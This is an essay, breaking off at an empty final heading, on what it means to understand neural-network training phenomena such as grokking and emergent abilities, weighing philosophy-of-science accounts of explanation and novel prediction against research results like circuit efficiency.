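# When a model of neural network training counts as adequately understood

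## What a training phenomenon is and what a model of one does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them using examples. Training produces patterns that nobody designed. For example, performance on new data may stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply, or error may fall, rise and fall again as networks get bigger. A training phenomenon is a repeatable pattern of this kind in how a network's weights, outputs or performance change during training or with its settings. Researchers try to explain such a pattern with a model, a simplified description from which the pattern follows. Deciding when a model is good enough to count as understanding is partly a question about neural networks and partly an old question in the philosophy of science.

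Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components that specify a deep learning system: the architecture (which operations the network applies, and in what order), the data, the task (a number for how badly the network is doing) and the learning rule that changes the weights. All four can be inspected, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. On their account, training is still hard to understand because the components interact in complex ways.

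### Training in one small example

On a clock with three hours, 0, 1 and 2, addition wraps round, so 2 + 2 makes 1, and there are nine possible sums. A small network could be trained on six of them (the training set), with the other three kept back (the test set). Given "1 + 1", the network uses its weights to compute three scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. If the logits are 2.0 for the right answer, "2", 1.0 for "0" and 0.0 for "1", a standard formula (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss on this sum is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, here about 0.41. It would be zero if that probability were 1.

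Gradient descent lowers the training loss by making small changes to the weights. For each weight, the computer calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then subtracts the slope times a number called the learning rate from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 becomes 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. Weight decay also pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. With a decay strength of 1, the same step subtracts a further 0.1 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so the weight becomes 0.25.

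After enough steps the training loss is close to zero, but the network may or may not have learned to add. It may have stored the six training answers as a table, in which case it can only guess at the three sums left out of training. Or its weights may carry out the wrap-round rule, in which case it gets all nine sums right. Only the test set distinguishes the two cases. In ordinary large-scale training the distinction is seldom dramatic, because test performance follows training performance closely.

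### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported a case where it does not. They trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language systems) of about 400,000 weights on tables like the one above, but for a clock with 97 hours. Each number entered as a bare symbol, with nothing to mark 5 as the neighbour of 6, so the network had to infer the missing entries from the ones it was given. They tried addition and many other operations. Their most striking run used division, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely rose before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They used the term grokking for cases like this, where a network fits its training data early but performs well on unseen data only much later.

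Much of the later work uses modular addition, which is clock addition with a larger clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) uses a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trains the network on 30% of them. Training accuracy reaches 100% almost at once, while test accuracy stays low until around 10,000 passes through the training data and then climbs to nearly 100%.

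The two papers differ on some of the conditions for grokking. In the addition set-up, grokking vanished without regularisation, which covers techniques such as weight decay that discourage needlessly complicated solutions. Power and colleagues made their headline run with no weight decay, to show how late the improvement can come. Anyone who proposes a model in which weight decay is indispensable has to explain that run. Power and colleagues also found that the delay depends steeply on the amount of data. For one operation, with 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two curves moved more or less together. Some operations never produced good test performance within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

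In double descent, a related pattern, test loss falls, rises and falls again as one setting increases, most famously the number of weights. Power and colleagues saw the same pattern over training time. On the division task, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell again.

It is unclear how common grokking is outside these tables. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, class it as an edge case, a counterintuitive effect that practitioners rarely meet, and note that attempts to observe the standard effect in realistic settings have failed so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that general-purpose language networks have shown conceptually similar behaviour, but that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions carry over to large-scale training.

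### Data and phenomena

The philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena in "Saving the Phenomena" (1988), and their distinction helps clarify what a model of grokking should explain. Someone who measures the melting point of lead gets a scatter of thermometer readings. These readings are data, and each depends on the instrument, the purity of the sample and the person reading the scale. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 °C. A theory of metals should explain the melting point, but it isn't expected to explain why the fourth reading was half a degree low.

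A single training run gives data in this sense. The random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, differs from run to run, and the test curve differs with it. Power and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with three seeds, or seven when timing the delay, and reported averages and medians. The phenomenon is that the delay exists and grows as the training set shrinks. The step at which one run's test curve turned upwards is a fact about that run, and a model of the phenomenon doesn't need to explain it.

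Three or seven seeds provide only weak evidence of what is stable across runs. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of language networks across seeds in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, but some runs differed substantially from the rest. The stable pattern also need not resemble any single run.

### The choice of measure

A pattern can also depend on how performance is scored. Suppose a network must produce an answer of ten tokens (units of text, such as digits), and the answer counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the answer is correct with probability *p*¹⁰.

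| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

Between the first two rows, per-token accuracy rises by 30 points and the strict score by fewer than 11. Between the last two rows, per-token accuracy rises by 15 points and the strict score by 49. A plot of the strict score alone shows a long flat stretch and then a leap, although the network has been improving steadily.

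Grokking also needs to be checked under more than one measure. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) derived the full course of training for a very simple network that only multiplies and adds, and found grokking there too. It showed that the sharp rise in test accuracy can be an artefact of the accuracy measure, with no switch from memorising to understanding. I would not extend that to the whole phenomenon, because in Power and colleagues' experiments the test loss also got worse for a very long time before it improved. The delay therefore appears under both measures, but the abruptness may not, and anyone proposing a model of grokking should say which of the two it explains.

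### The dispute over sudden abilities

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about networks of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which large language models scored no better than chance up to some size and far better beyond it. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", where "model" means the network itself. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then its score jumped at 13 billion weights. If abilities arise this way, nobody can predict them, including the dangerous ones, by extrapolating from smaller networks.

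Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the task score had not changed. They did not think scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get every part of a long answer right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring explains most of the sudden jumps in ability seen as language models grow. They took GPT-3's answers to two arithmetic tasks and changed only the measure, from whether every digit was correct to how many digits were wrong. Performance then improved smoothly with size instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, the smaller networks, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, scored above chance.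 In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities marked by human annotators appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

For multi-digit arithmetic this is strong evidence, since the answers are the same and only the measure changes. The general claim is less certain, because a smoother measure may measure something else. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) shows this with the Brier score, a squared-error measure, where lower is better, that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a network that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average. One that always divides its probability equally scores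 half that, 0.75, even though neither network's output depends on the question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks keep their discontinuities under the supposedly smoothing measures.

To my mind's eye the most useful contribution since then concerns seeds, and it is awkward for both camps.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. Depending on the seed, the plot of score against size showed either a jump or a steady climb. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually.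 The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure based on loss, so the all-or-nothing scoring alone did not create them. They found the same split in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights, after randomly resetting its last layers 80 times and training it further each time on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. On this evidence, the jump is real for a single network, while the probability of success changes smoothly with size. However, success first becomes possible quite abruptly, at a minimum size well below the one where most runs succeed. Nobody trains the largest networks hundreds of times, so applying these findings to them is an extrapolation.

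Smooth loss curves can also mislead. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the overall loss into the losses on single examples, then split those by the direction in which the weights were moving. They found sudden improvements on groups of related examples that the average had hidden. In a network learning three-digit addition, grouping examples by their individual loss curves recovered the digit positions, and grouping them by the curves for each direction also recovered the skill of carrying.

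By 2026 the debate had moved from whether sudden abilities exist to which of them reflect a change inside the network. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not others, and they consider the link to internal mechanisms an open question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out checks for anyone claiming a jump: using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal quantities that change before the visible score does.

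### What a model contains

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is small enough to show all the parts of a model. It starts by assuming that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights *N* grows, following a power law (*N*/*c*)^α with α negative, and that each token is right or wrong independently of the others. The independence assumption is false, as they say in a footnote, but they keep it because the results still match the shape of the observed curves. A deliberately false simplification like this is called an idealisation.

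The model's quantities include the number of weights and the answer length *L*, which are known in advance, and the constants *c* and α, which are free parameters, set by fitting the data. In the derivation, the probability of a correct token is *e* to the power of minus the loss, and the probability of a fully correct answer is roughly that number to the power *L*. For large *L*, the resulting curve is flat and then steep.

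Last, a model has a range of application. This one covers long answers with all-or-nothing scoring, in families of networks whose loss falls smoothly. It does not explain why the loss follows a power law, which is the separate problem of scaling laws, or the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. Simon and colleagues want any theory of deep learning to state such limits explicitly, as physicists do when they teach where a theory breaks down.

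A model of grokking has the same parts with different contents. It must include some account of how weights change during training, and the best-known accounts describe a competition between a memorising solution and a general one. It too will leave out nearly everything about the real network and include false assumptions. Which properties must such a model have before we say the phenomenon is understood?

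## The difference between computing a result and understanding it

Recomputing the training run from the start gives a model of grokking that leaves nothing out and assumes nothing false. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this model is always available. From the weights and an input, anyone can calculate every intermediate value in the network, then the output, the loss, the gradients and the updated weights. They grant that this is a perfect explanation "in some sense", because it reproduces whatever the network does, but they find it obviously lacking.

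A training run is hard to understand partly because it involves so many calculations. Power and colleagues' division run involved about 400 billion updates to individual weights, and a person reading one per second would need more than 12,000 years to read them all.

### An argument that proves too much

As an argument, the puzzle has four premises:

1. Researchers know every equation of training, and they can record every weight, example and random number in a run.
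2. By repeating the calculation, they can derive any training phenomenon exactly.
3. A derivation of a phenomenon from true equations and true starting conditions explains it.
4. Anyone who has an explanation of a phenomenon understands it.

It follows that anyone with the code and records of a run that grokked understands grokking. Nobody believes this, so at least one premise must be false.

Researchers know the equations, but their records may not quite be enough to reproduce a run exactly. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding in the last digit, and over many steps two supposedly identical runs can drift apart. Experimenters can usually prevent this, though training then runs more slowly, so the puzzle doesn't depend on it.

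Premise 2 overstates what a rerun provides. A rerun produces one curve, for one seed and one training set, which is data in Bogen and Woodward's sense. Showing that the delay grows as the training set shrinks requires carrying out and comparing many runs. With enough computing power, an experimenter could do this for every seed and setting of interest, which would repair the premise, but "prediction" would be a strange word for it. A computer can finish calculating tomorrow's weather today, but calculating the result of a training run takes as long as the run itself on the same hardware, because the calculation is the run. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* treats an explanation as a cognitive tool that helps people generate new predictions, whereas a rerun gives the new result without helping anyone anticipate it.

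Quick and accurate prediction would not be enough for understanding either. TeachThought's *Richard Feynman On Knowing Versus Understanding* reprints a passage in which the physicist gave the example of the Maya. They calculated eclipses very precisely by counting and subtracting certain numbers, without discussing what the moon was or even the idea that it went round.

The step from deriving to explaining is the weakest. In the 1940s, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defended a view close to premise 3, on which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and initial conditions. In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart keeps the idea that an explanation is an argument leading to the thing explained, but he also requires, among other things, that it contain no irrelevant information. In Henry Kyburg's classic example, someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample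 of table salt. All salt under this spell dissolves in water, so one can validly deduce that the sample will dissolve, but the spell does not explain why.

Which parts of a calculation are relevant depends on the question. The value of one particular weight, say 0.3 at step 5,000 of one run, depends on a huge number of earlier updates, so the full calculation may be the best explanation of it. But nearly all those numbers are irrelevant to why networks grok at all, since runs with other seeds have quite different numbers and also grok. The calculation contains the relevant facts, but nothing in it distinguishes them from the rest.

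Premise 4 fails because a hard disk can hold an explanation without understanding it. Beisbart describes the abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills requires of anyone who understands why something is so. They must be able to follow an explanation, put it in their own words and draw the right conclusion from it. They must also be able to say what would have happened if the explaining facts had been slightly different, and what would have explained a slightly different outcome. Someone who understands grokking in this sense can say roughly how doubling the weight decay would change the delay, while someone who only has the records would have to train another network to find out.

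### Knowing a correct explanation

The most economical answer to what understanding requires beyond a derivation is knowledge. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa treats understanding as scientific knowledge of explanations. In the simplest version of this account, someone understands why *p* exactly when, for some *q*, they know that *q* explains *p*. Khalifa breaks this down into knowing that *p* and *q* are both true and knowing the correct explanatory link between them. Michael Strevens holds a similar view, that to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He considers grasping psychologically important, so for him the explanation alone does not settle whether a person understands.

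In grokking, a network's test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy. One explanation is that weight decay gradually favours a general solution over a memorised one. A researcher who understands the delay this way knows that it is real, that weight decay has this effect in the network, and that the effect causes the delay. The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because weight decay could have the same effect in a network whose delay has some other cause. This explanation also cannot account for Power and colleagues' run without weight decay.

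In *Scientific understanding*, the philosopher Henk de Regt notes that scientists often get their understanding from theories and models that are highly unrealistic or even completely fictional. He raises this as a difficulty for the view that understanding depends on truth. Models of training also contain many false assumptions, such as the assumption in Schaeffer and colleagues' model that tokens are independent.

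A defender can reply that only the parts of an explanation that account for the result need to be correct. Beisbart allows explanations to be highly idealised and excludes only those that are false, or fail to fit the data, in all respects. Schaeffer and colleagues' model explains the jump by the fact that a long answer needs many tokens to be right at once, which is true of the network whether or not the tokens are independent. The reply works here because the idealisation, that tokens are independent, can be separated from the part that explains the jump. It fails for a model whose central mechanism is fictional, because the part meant to explain the result is then false.

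### Seeing the consequences without the calculation

De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, call a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. According to Beisbart, de Regt later held that people understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and does not contradict itself.

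The physicist Paul Dirac said that he understood an equation if he had "a way of figuring out the characteristics of its solution without actually solving it". Feynman repeated this remark in a passage that the blog post *physics by seat of pants* (2009) reproduces. He was warning against the belief that a person who knows the equations thoroughly as mathematics thereby knows the physics.

Weight decay is a simple example. If it shrinks a weight by a tenth at each step and nothing else changes the weight, we can see without calculating any steps that the weight will approach zero but never cross it, that large weights will lose more per step than small ones, and that doubling the decay strength should roughly halve the time a weight takes to shrink to half its size. Calculation puts that time at about 6.6 steps for the original strength and 3.1 for the doubled strength.

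The equations for a whole network are made of simple operations, but nobody can look at them and see that test accuracy will stay low for a hundred thousand steps. Physicists face the same problem. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, Feynman remarks that the equations for the sun as a ball of hydrogen gas describe a sun without sunspots. He meant that the spots are in the equations, but physicists had not found a way to get them out.

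De Regt and Dieks call their account contextual because which theories pass the test can depend on the period and the scientists. Lord Kelvin thought a physicist understood a subject if he could make a mechanical model of it, but quantum theory later made this unworkable as a general test. Among people who study training, a physicist might immediately see what an equation for average weight size implies, while a colleague who thinks in circuits has to compute the result.

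This invites the complaint that "context" will excuse anything. The review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that he is throwing too much into a catch-all, but credits him with the answer that the criterion itself is fairly specific. It requires a particular performance, which an outsider can check by asking a scientist for the consequences in advance. Only the skills and tools that make the performance possible vary. This reply seems fair as far as it goes, but people can also be fluent in a false theory. Only the requirement that the explanation agree with the evidence guards against that, and the strength of that safeguard depends a good deal on how much evidence one demands.

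### Evidence that links the model to its target

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the connection between a model and the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

She illustrates it with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest free square, repeating this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, which showed that segregation could arise from fairly mild individual preferences, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. Why actual cities are segregated is a how-actually question, and answering it takes evidence that such preferences drive real people's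 moves. Researchers found limited evidence of this only in the early 1990s. If they had instead found that institutional racism caused all real segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even though its results would have been the same.

Sullivan cares much less about the model's inner workings. It makes no difference whether Schelling used coins or a computer, and nobody needs to trace any particular coin to understand why the coins segregate. For the same reason, a model of grokking doesn't need to follow individual weights.

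She writes about networks used as models of other things, such as disease, whereas in the study of training the network is the target. The distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations carries over easily. Levi and colleagues' very simple network shows one way grokking can arise, but only measurements on transformers can show whether Power and colleagues' transformers grok for the same reason.

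Beisbart objects that evidence of a good link leaves out too much. For scientists to understand the weather through a network that predicts it, the network has to contain an explanation of the weather. They typically do not know whether it does, so they can neither accept the explanation nor reason with it. Sullivan has a partial reply. She says that her argument does not rest on any positive notion of understanding, and she agrees that some questions require knowledge of how a model works inside. On this reading, any explanatory model needs evidence for the link, but something else must supply the explanation. The objection has less force against models of training than against weather networks, because researchers usually write models of training themselves in a few equations and can read them.

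### What the complete calculation lacks

Every statement in the complete calculation is true, so neither Khalifa nor Strevens can call it wrong. On Khalifa's account, someone who has the calculation still doesn't know which few of the 400 billion updates, or which pattern in them, explains the delay. Strevens could add that nobody can grasp an explanation that long.

De Regt and Dieks can dismiss the case more quickly, because they test for what a scientist can see without exact calculation, and this case involves only exact calculation. It lacks any theory from which someone could anticipate a late rise in test accuracy.

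By Sullivan's measure, link uncertainty, the calculation does as well as possible because the model and its target are the same process. Yet it explains almost nothing about grokking in general, so good evidence for the link is not enough for understanding. To say what is missing, Sullivan would have to turn to the explanatory question, which determines how much detail an answer should include. Jeffares and van der Schaar object that the calculation has no practical use, which is a point about what explanations are for.

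### Counting prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar deliberately constructed an absurd explanation. They took a published set-up for double descent and Power and colleagues' set-up for grokking, rounded the networks' weights, and counted how many were prime. In both cases the count, averaged over ten seeds, accurately tracked test performance without using the test answers, so a single number appeared to unify two famous puzzles. They also supplied a mock mechanism, in which training subtly favours prime-valued weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

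The number of weights that round to a prime follows test performance only because both vary with something else, chiefly the size of the weights. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight has to reach about 1.5 before it can round to 2, the smallest prime. Most weights in the grokking network start far below that. Jeffares and van der Schaar's formula puts the starting weights in a layer of 10,000 between −0.01 and 0.01, so they all round to zero. The weights grow later in training, as test accuracy is rising, and some then round to primes. In the double descent plot, network size also matters, because the plot shows the total number of primes and a bigger network has more weights to count.

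The prime count does rise and test performance does improve, but on Khalifa's account the explanation fails because the supposed link between them is false. New Books Network's *Kareem Khalifa, Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* summarises his view that people improve their understanding by considering plausible alternative explanations, comparing them and rejecting some. The alternative here is weight size, and an experiment could separate the two explanations. A weight of 3.49 rounds to 3, which is prime, while a weight of 3.51 rounds to 4, which is not. Nudging many such weights past 3.5 would change the prime count a good deal but hardly change the network's answers. Rejecting the prime explanation does not automatically vindicate the one based on weight size, and Jeffares and van der Schaar warn that the latter may not offer much broader insight either.

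The prime theory is harder for de Regt and Dieks to exclude. It is easy to use, since anyone can see without calculating that more primes should mean better performance, and it agrees with both sets of results. They have to require that it also agree with evidence beyond the curves that suggested it. For example, the theory implies that pushing weights towards prime values should improve networks, an idea that Jeffares and van der Schaar mention only to dismiss as a dead end. De Regt also wants understanding to connect a phenomenon with what scientists already accept, but nothing in the equations of gradient descent distinguishes 3 from 3.2.

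On Sullivan's account, the model lacks the link needed for understanding, because nobody has any evidence that primes affect performance. She would also count it against the model that the analysis of weight sizes points to a different cause.

Beisbart's combined list of conditions requires an explanation that is correct and contains no irrelevant information. The person who has it must accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it. The complete calculation fails on relevance and on the ability to reason, while the prime count fails on correctness and justification. These faults have so little in common that fixing one doesn't fix the other and may make it worse. Someone who keeps adding detail to a model until every number is right moves towards the complete calculation, but may end up with something like the prime count if they instead keep simplifying until one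 quantity follows the curve.

### Understanding in degrees

Most people who study grokking are in neither position, and it is natural to say that they partly understand it. Khalifa's account allows for this. According to the review of his *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person's understanding depends on how completely they grasp the "explanatory nexus" and how closely their grasp resembles scientific knowledge. The nexus is the set of correct explanations of a phenomenon, together with the relations between them. Completeness depends on how many of these explanations and relations the person grasps, how important they are, and how detailed the grasp is.

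These measures can conflict. Suppose one researcher has read about four factors that contribute to the delay in grokking but has checked none of them. Another knows of only one, but has tested it against rival explanations in a dozen experiments. The first grasps more of the nexus, while the second has something closer to scientific knowledge. Khalifa's comparisons hold other things equal, so his account leaves open which of these two understands grokking better.

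Abilities such as those on Hills's list also come in degrees, which suggests a more practical way to measure understanding by how far from the familiar case a researcher can go and still answer correctly. For grokking, an easy question might be about the effect of slightly less training data. A question about a different arithmetic operation would be harder, and one about a different architecture or a network trained on ordinary text would be harder still.

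### From "partly" to "adequately"

None of these scales defines how much understanding is adequate. The point at which a person begins to understand at all is too low, because a student who has just begun to understand grokking doesn't understand it adequately. Beisbart uses a rather low threshold for understanding at all and leaves its exact position implicit. Even a low threshold is useful, since it excludes the complete calculation and the prime count.

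It is hard to define adequate understanding as some distance short of ideal understanding, partly because philosophers disagree about what ideal understanding is. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) argue that grasping, novel predictions and transparency are not reasonable conditions for it, which would remove several requirements that other philosophers rely on. Even if philosophers agreed on the ideal, that would not determine how far short of it adequate understanding could fall.

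According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, de Regt and his collaborators have begun studying whether there could be a common benchmark for degrees of understanding in humans and machines. Such a benchmark could rank people, and perhaps models, by what they enable someone to infer, but a person would still have to choose the score that counts as adequate understanding. That choice can't be based on a feeling of having understood, because the same feeling can accompany very poor explanations.

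Making the question precise allows more progress. "Why does test accuracy rise late?" could mean why it rises after training accuracy rather than with it, why it rises at step 100,000 rather than step 50,000, or why it rises abruptly rather than gradually. A model in which a general solution slowly displaces a memorised one might explain the lateness but have no bearing on the exact step. Once the alternative is specified, there is a definite answer to whether the model, with its supporting evidence, explains why the observed result occurred instead. "Partly" then means that the model explains some of these contrasts, and "adequately" means that it explains all the contrasts on an agreed list.

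People, not the network, decide which questions a model of training must answer. They choose according to what they want the model for, so adequacy is relative to their choice. It is not arbitrary, because after they have chosen the questions, they can still be wrong about whether a model answers them. Any list should also include questions about what happens in training runs that nobody used to build the model. Counting primes worked very well on the runs that Jeffares and van der Schaar did use.

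## Predicting experiments that have not been run

Philosophers call a model's successful prediction novel in two senses. It is novel in the temporal sense if nobody knew the result when the model appeared, and in the use sense if the model's builders did not rely on the result, even if everyone knew it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein derived the excess in 1915 without tuning any number to obtain it, so philosophers often count this retrodiction (the derivation of a result already known) as novel in the use sense. His prediction of how much the sun bends starlight, which astronomers tested in 1919, was novel in both senses.

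The use sense of novelty matters more for models of training, so a novel prediction is a consequence of the model that its builders did not use to construct it and that someone then tests. Every model of grokking accounts for the delay between training and test accuracy because its builders set out to explain it, so this success does little to distinguish the models.

### Why novel success might count for more

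The usual argument has four premises:

1. When a model agrees with a result, either it is roughly right about the cause, or its builders adjusted it until it agreed, or they were lucky.
2. If the builders used the result, adjustment could have produced the agreement whether or not the model is right.
3. If they did not use it, adjustment cannot be the reason.
4. Luck is improbable when the prediction is specific and surprising.

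It follows that agreement with a specific result the builders did not use is better evidence that the model is right than agreement with one they did use. Premise 2 holds only if the builders had something to adjust. The Mercury derivation had nothing to adjust, so it impressed physicists even though the result was already known. Premise 1 leaves out the possibility that a wrong model shares a consequence with the right one. One more run like Jeffares and van der Schaar's, for example, would have "confirmed" the prime theory too. The new experiment therefore has to differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

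*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) puts the argument in statistical terms. Measurements contain noise, and a flexible enough formula will fit the noise along with the trend. Suppose measurements at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 3.9 and 5.1. A polynomial with five free parameters passes through all five points exactly, while the best straight line misses each of them slightly. At *x* = 6 the line gives 6.04 and the polynomial gives 10.1. A sixth measurement of 5.9 would show that the polynomial had overfit the first five. Researchers test neural networks on data held out from training for the same reason.

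The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would very probably have failed if it were false. By this standard, novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for support. If someone counts 83 right answers out of 100 and concludes that the network got 83 right, the hypothesis comes from the data, but it is still well supported because a careful count would very probably not have given 83 if the true number were different. Predicting that a tenth seed will grok after nine have done so is novel, but it is a weak test of any particular model of grokking because nearly every model would pass it.

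Others think that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. If two researchers write down the same equations, one the day before an experiment and the other the day after, the result has the same probability under the equations both times. Hitchcock and Sober largely accept this. They treat successful prediction as evidence that the builder avoided overfitting, which is unnecessary for anyone who can inspect how the builder arrived at the model. Readers of machine-learning papers seldom can, because small training runs take little compute, so researchers can try many versions of a model, and few publish the ones that failed. For these readers, it is still informative to know whether the prediction came before the experiment.

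### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used a model of grokking to predict two kinds of behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. They suppose that training on a task such as clock addition can build two kinds of circuit. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out an identifiable function. A memorising circuit reproduces the training answers but fails on other examples, while a generalising circuit carries out the rule. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* had already described a generalising circuit that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Real networks may not divide so neatly into these two kinds of circuit.

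Even when a network gets every training sum right, scaling up all its logits by the same factor still lowers its loss. On the three-hour clock, doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the answer unchanged and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. But larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues measure the size of the weights by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, and call a circuit efficient if it produces a given logit with a small norm. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so a circuit with a norm of 1 incurs a quarter of the penalty of a circuit that needs a norm of 2 to produce the same logits.

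On their account, three ingredients are enough for grokking:

1. Both kinds of circuit do well on the training data, but only the generalising circuit does well on the test data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

Training builds the memorising circuit first, so the network fits its training data but performs poorly on test data. Once the generalising circuit has developed, gradient descent can lower the total loss further by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit, and test accuracy rises.

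They checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits. One table gave the right answer to every sum. The other gave right answers to the training sums and confident wrong answers to the rest. Gradient descent changed only how strongly each table contributed. The simulation grokked when the general table had a norm of 1, the other had a norm of 2, and the starting value held the general table back. When they raised the general table's norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When they let both tables grow at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately. Since they built in all three ingredients by hand, the simulation shows that the ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not whether transformers have them.

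The novel predictions come from asking why the generalising circuit should be more efficient. A rule already covers an extra training sum, while a table of memorised answers needs another entry. As the training set grows, the memorising circuit should therefore need a larger norm to produce the same logits, and the generalising circuit should not. With only a handful of examples, the memorising circuit should be more efficient. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size in between. That size depends on their relative efficiency and not on the strength of weight decay, provided there is some.

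### One circuit or a mixture

The expected outcome near the critical size is less clear, because training could settle on one circuit or on a blend. Which of these happens depends on how the norm grows with a circuit's strength. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the output by *c*^κ. A circuit with norm *P* at strength 1 should therefore need a norm of *Pg*^(1/κ) at strength *g*.

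Let the generalising circuit have strength *g* and norm *P*, and the memorising circuit strength *m* and norm *Q*, and suppose that both give the same logits on the training data. The training loss then depends only on the total *g* + *m*. For any fixed total, weight decay alone settles the division, by making this sum as small as possible:

*P*²*g*^(2/κ) + *Q*²*m*^(2/κ)

Take the critical size, where the norms are equal, and set both norms and the total strength to 1.

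| κ | Penalty with one circuit | Penalty with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 |

The threshold is κ = 2. Above it, each extra unit of strength adds a smaller penalty than the one before, so the total penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the strength. Below it, each extra unit adds a larger penalty, so spreading the strength across circuits keeps the total lower.

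When the efficiencies differ and κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes everything. When κ is below 2, the minimum lies where moving a little strength from one circuit to the other makes no difference, which gives

*g*/*m* = (*Q*/*P*)^(2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2 and *Q*/*P* = 2, so the exponent is 3 and the general table should end up eight times as strong as the other. As κ approaches 2, the exponent grows without limit and the mixture becomes a single circuit. The model does not determine κ for a transformer. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's lead authors, has said that measurements seemed to falsify the power law itself.

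### Four predictions and their tests

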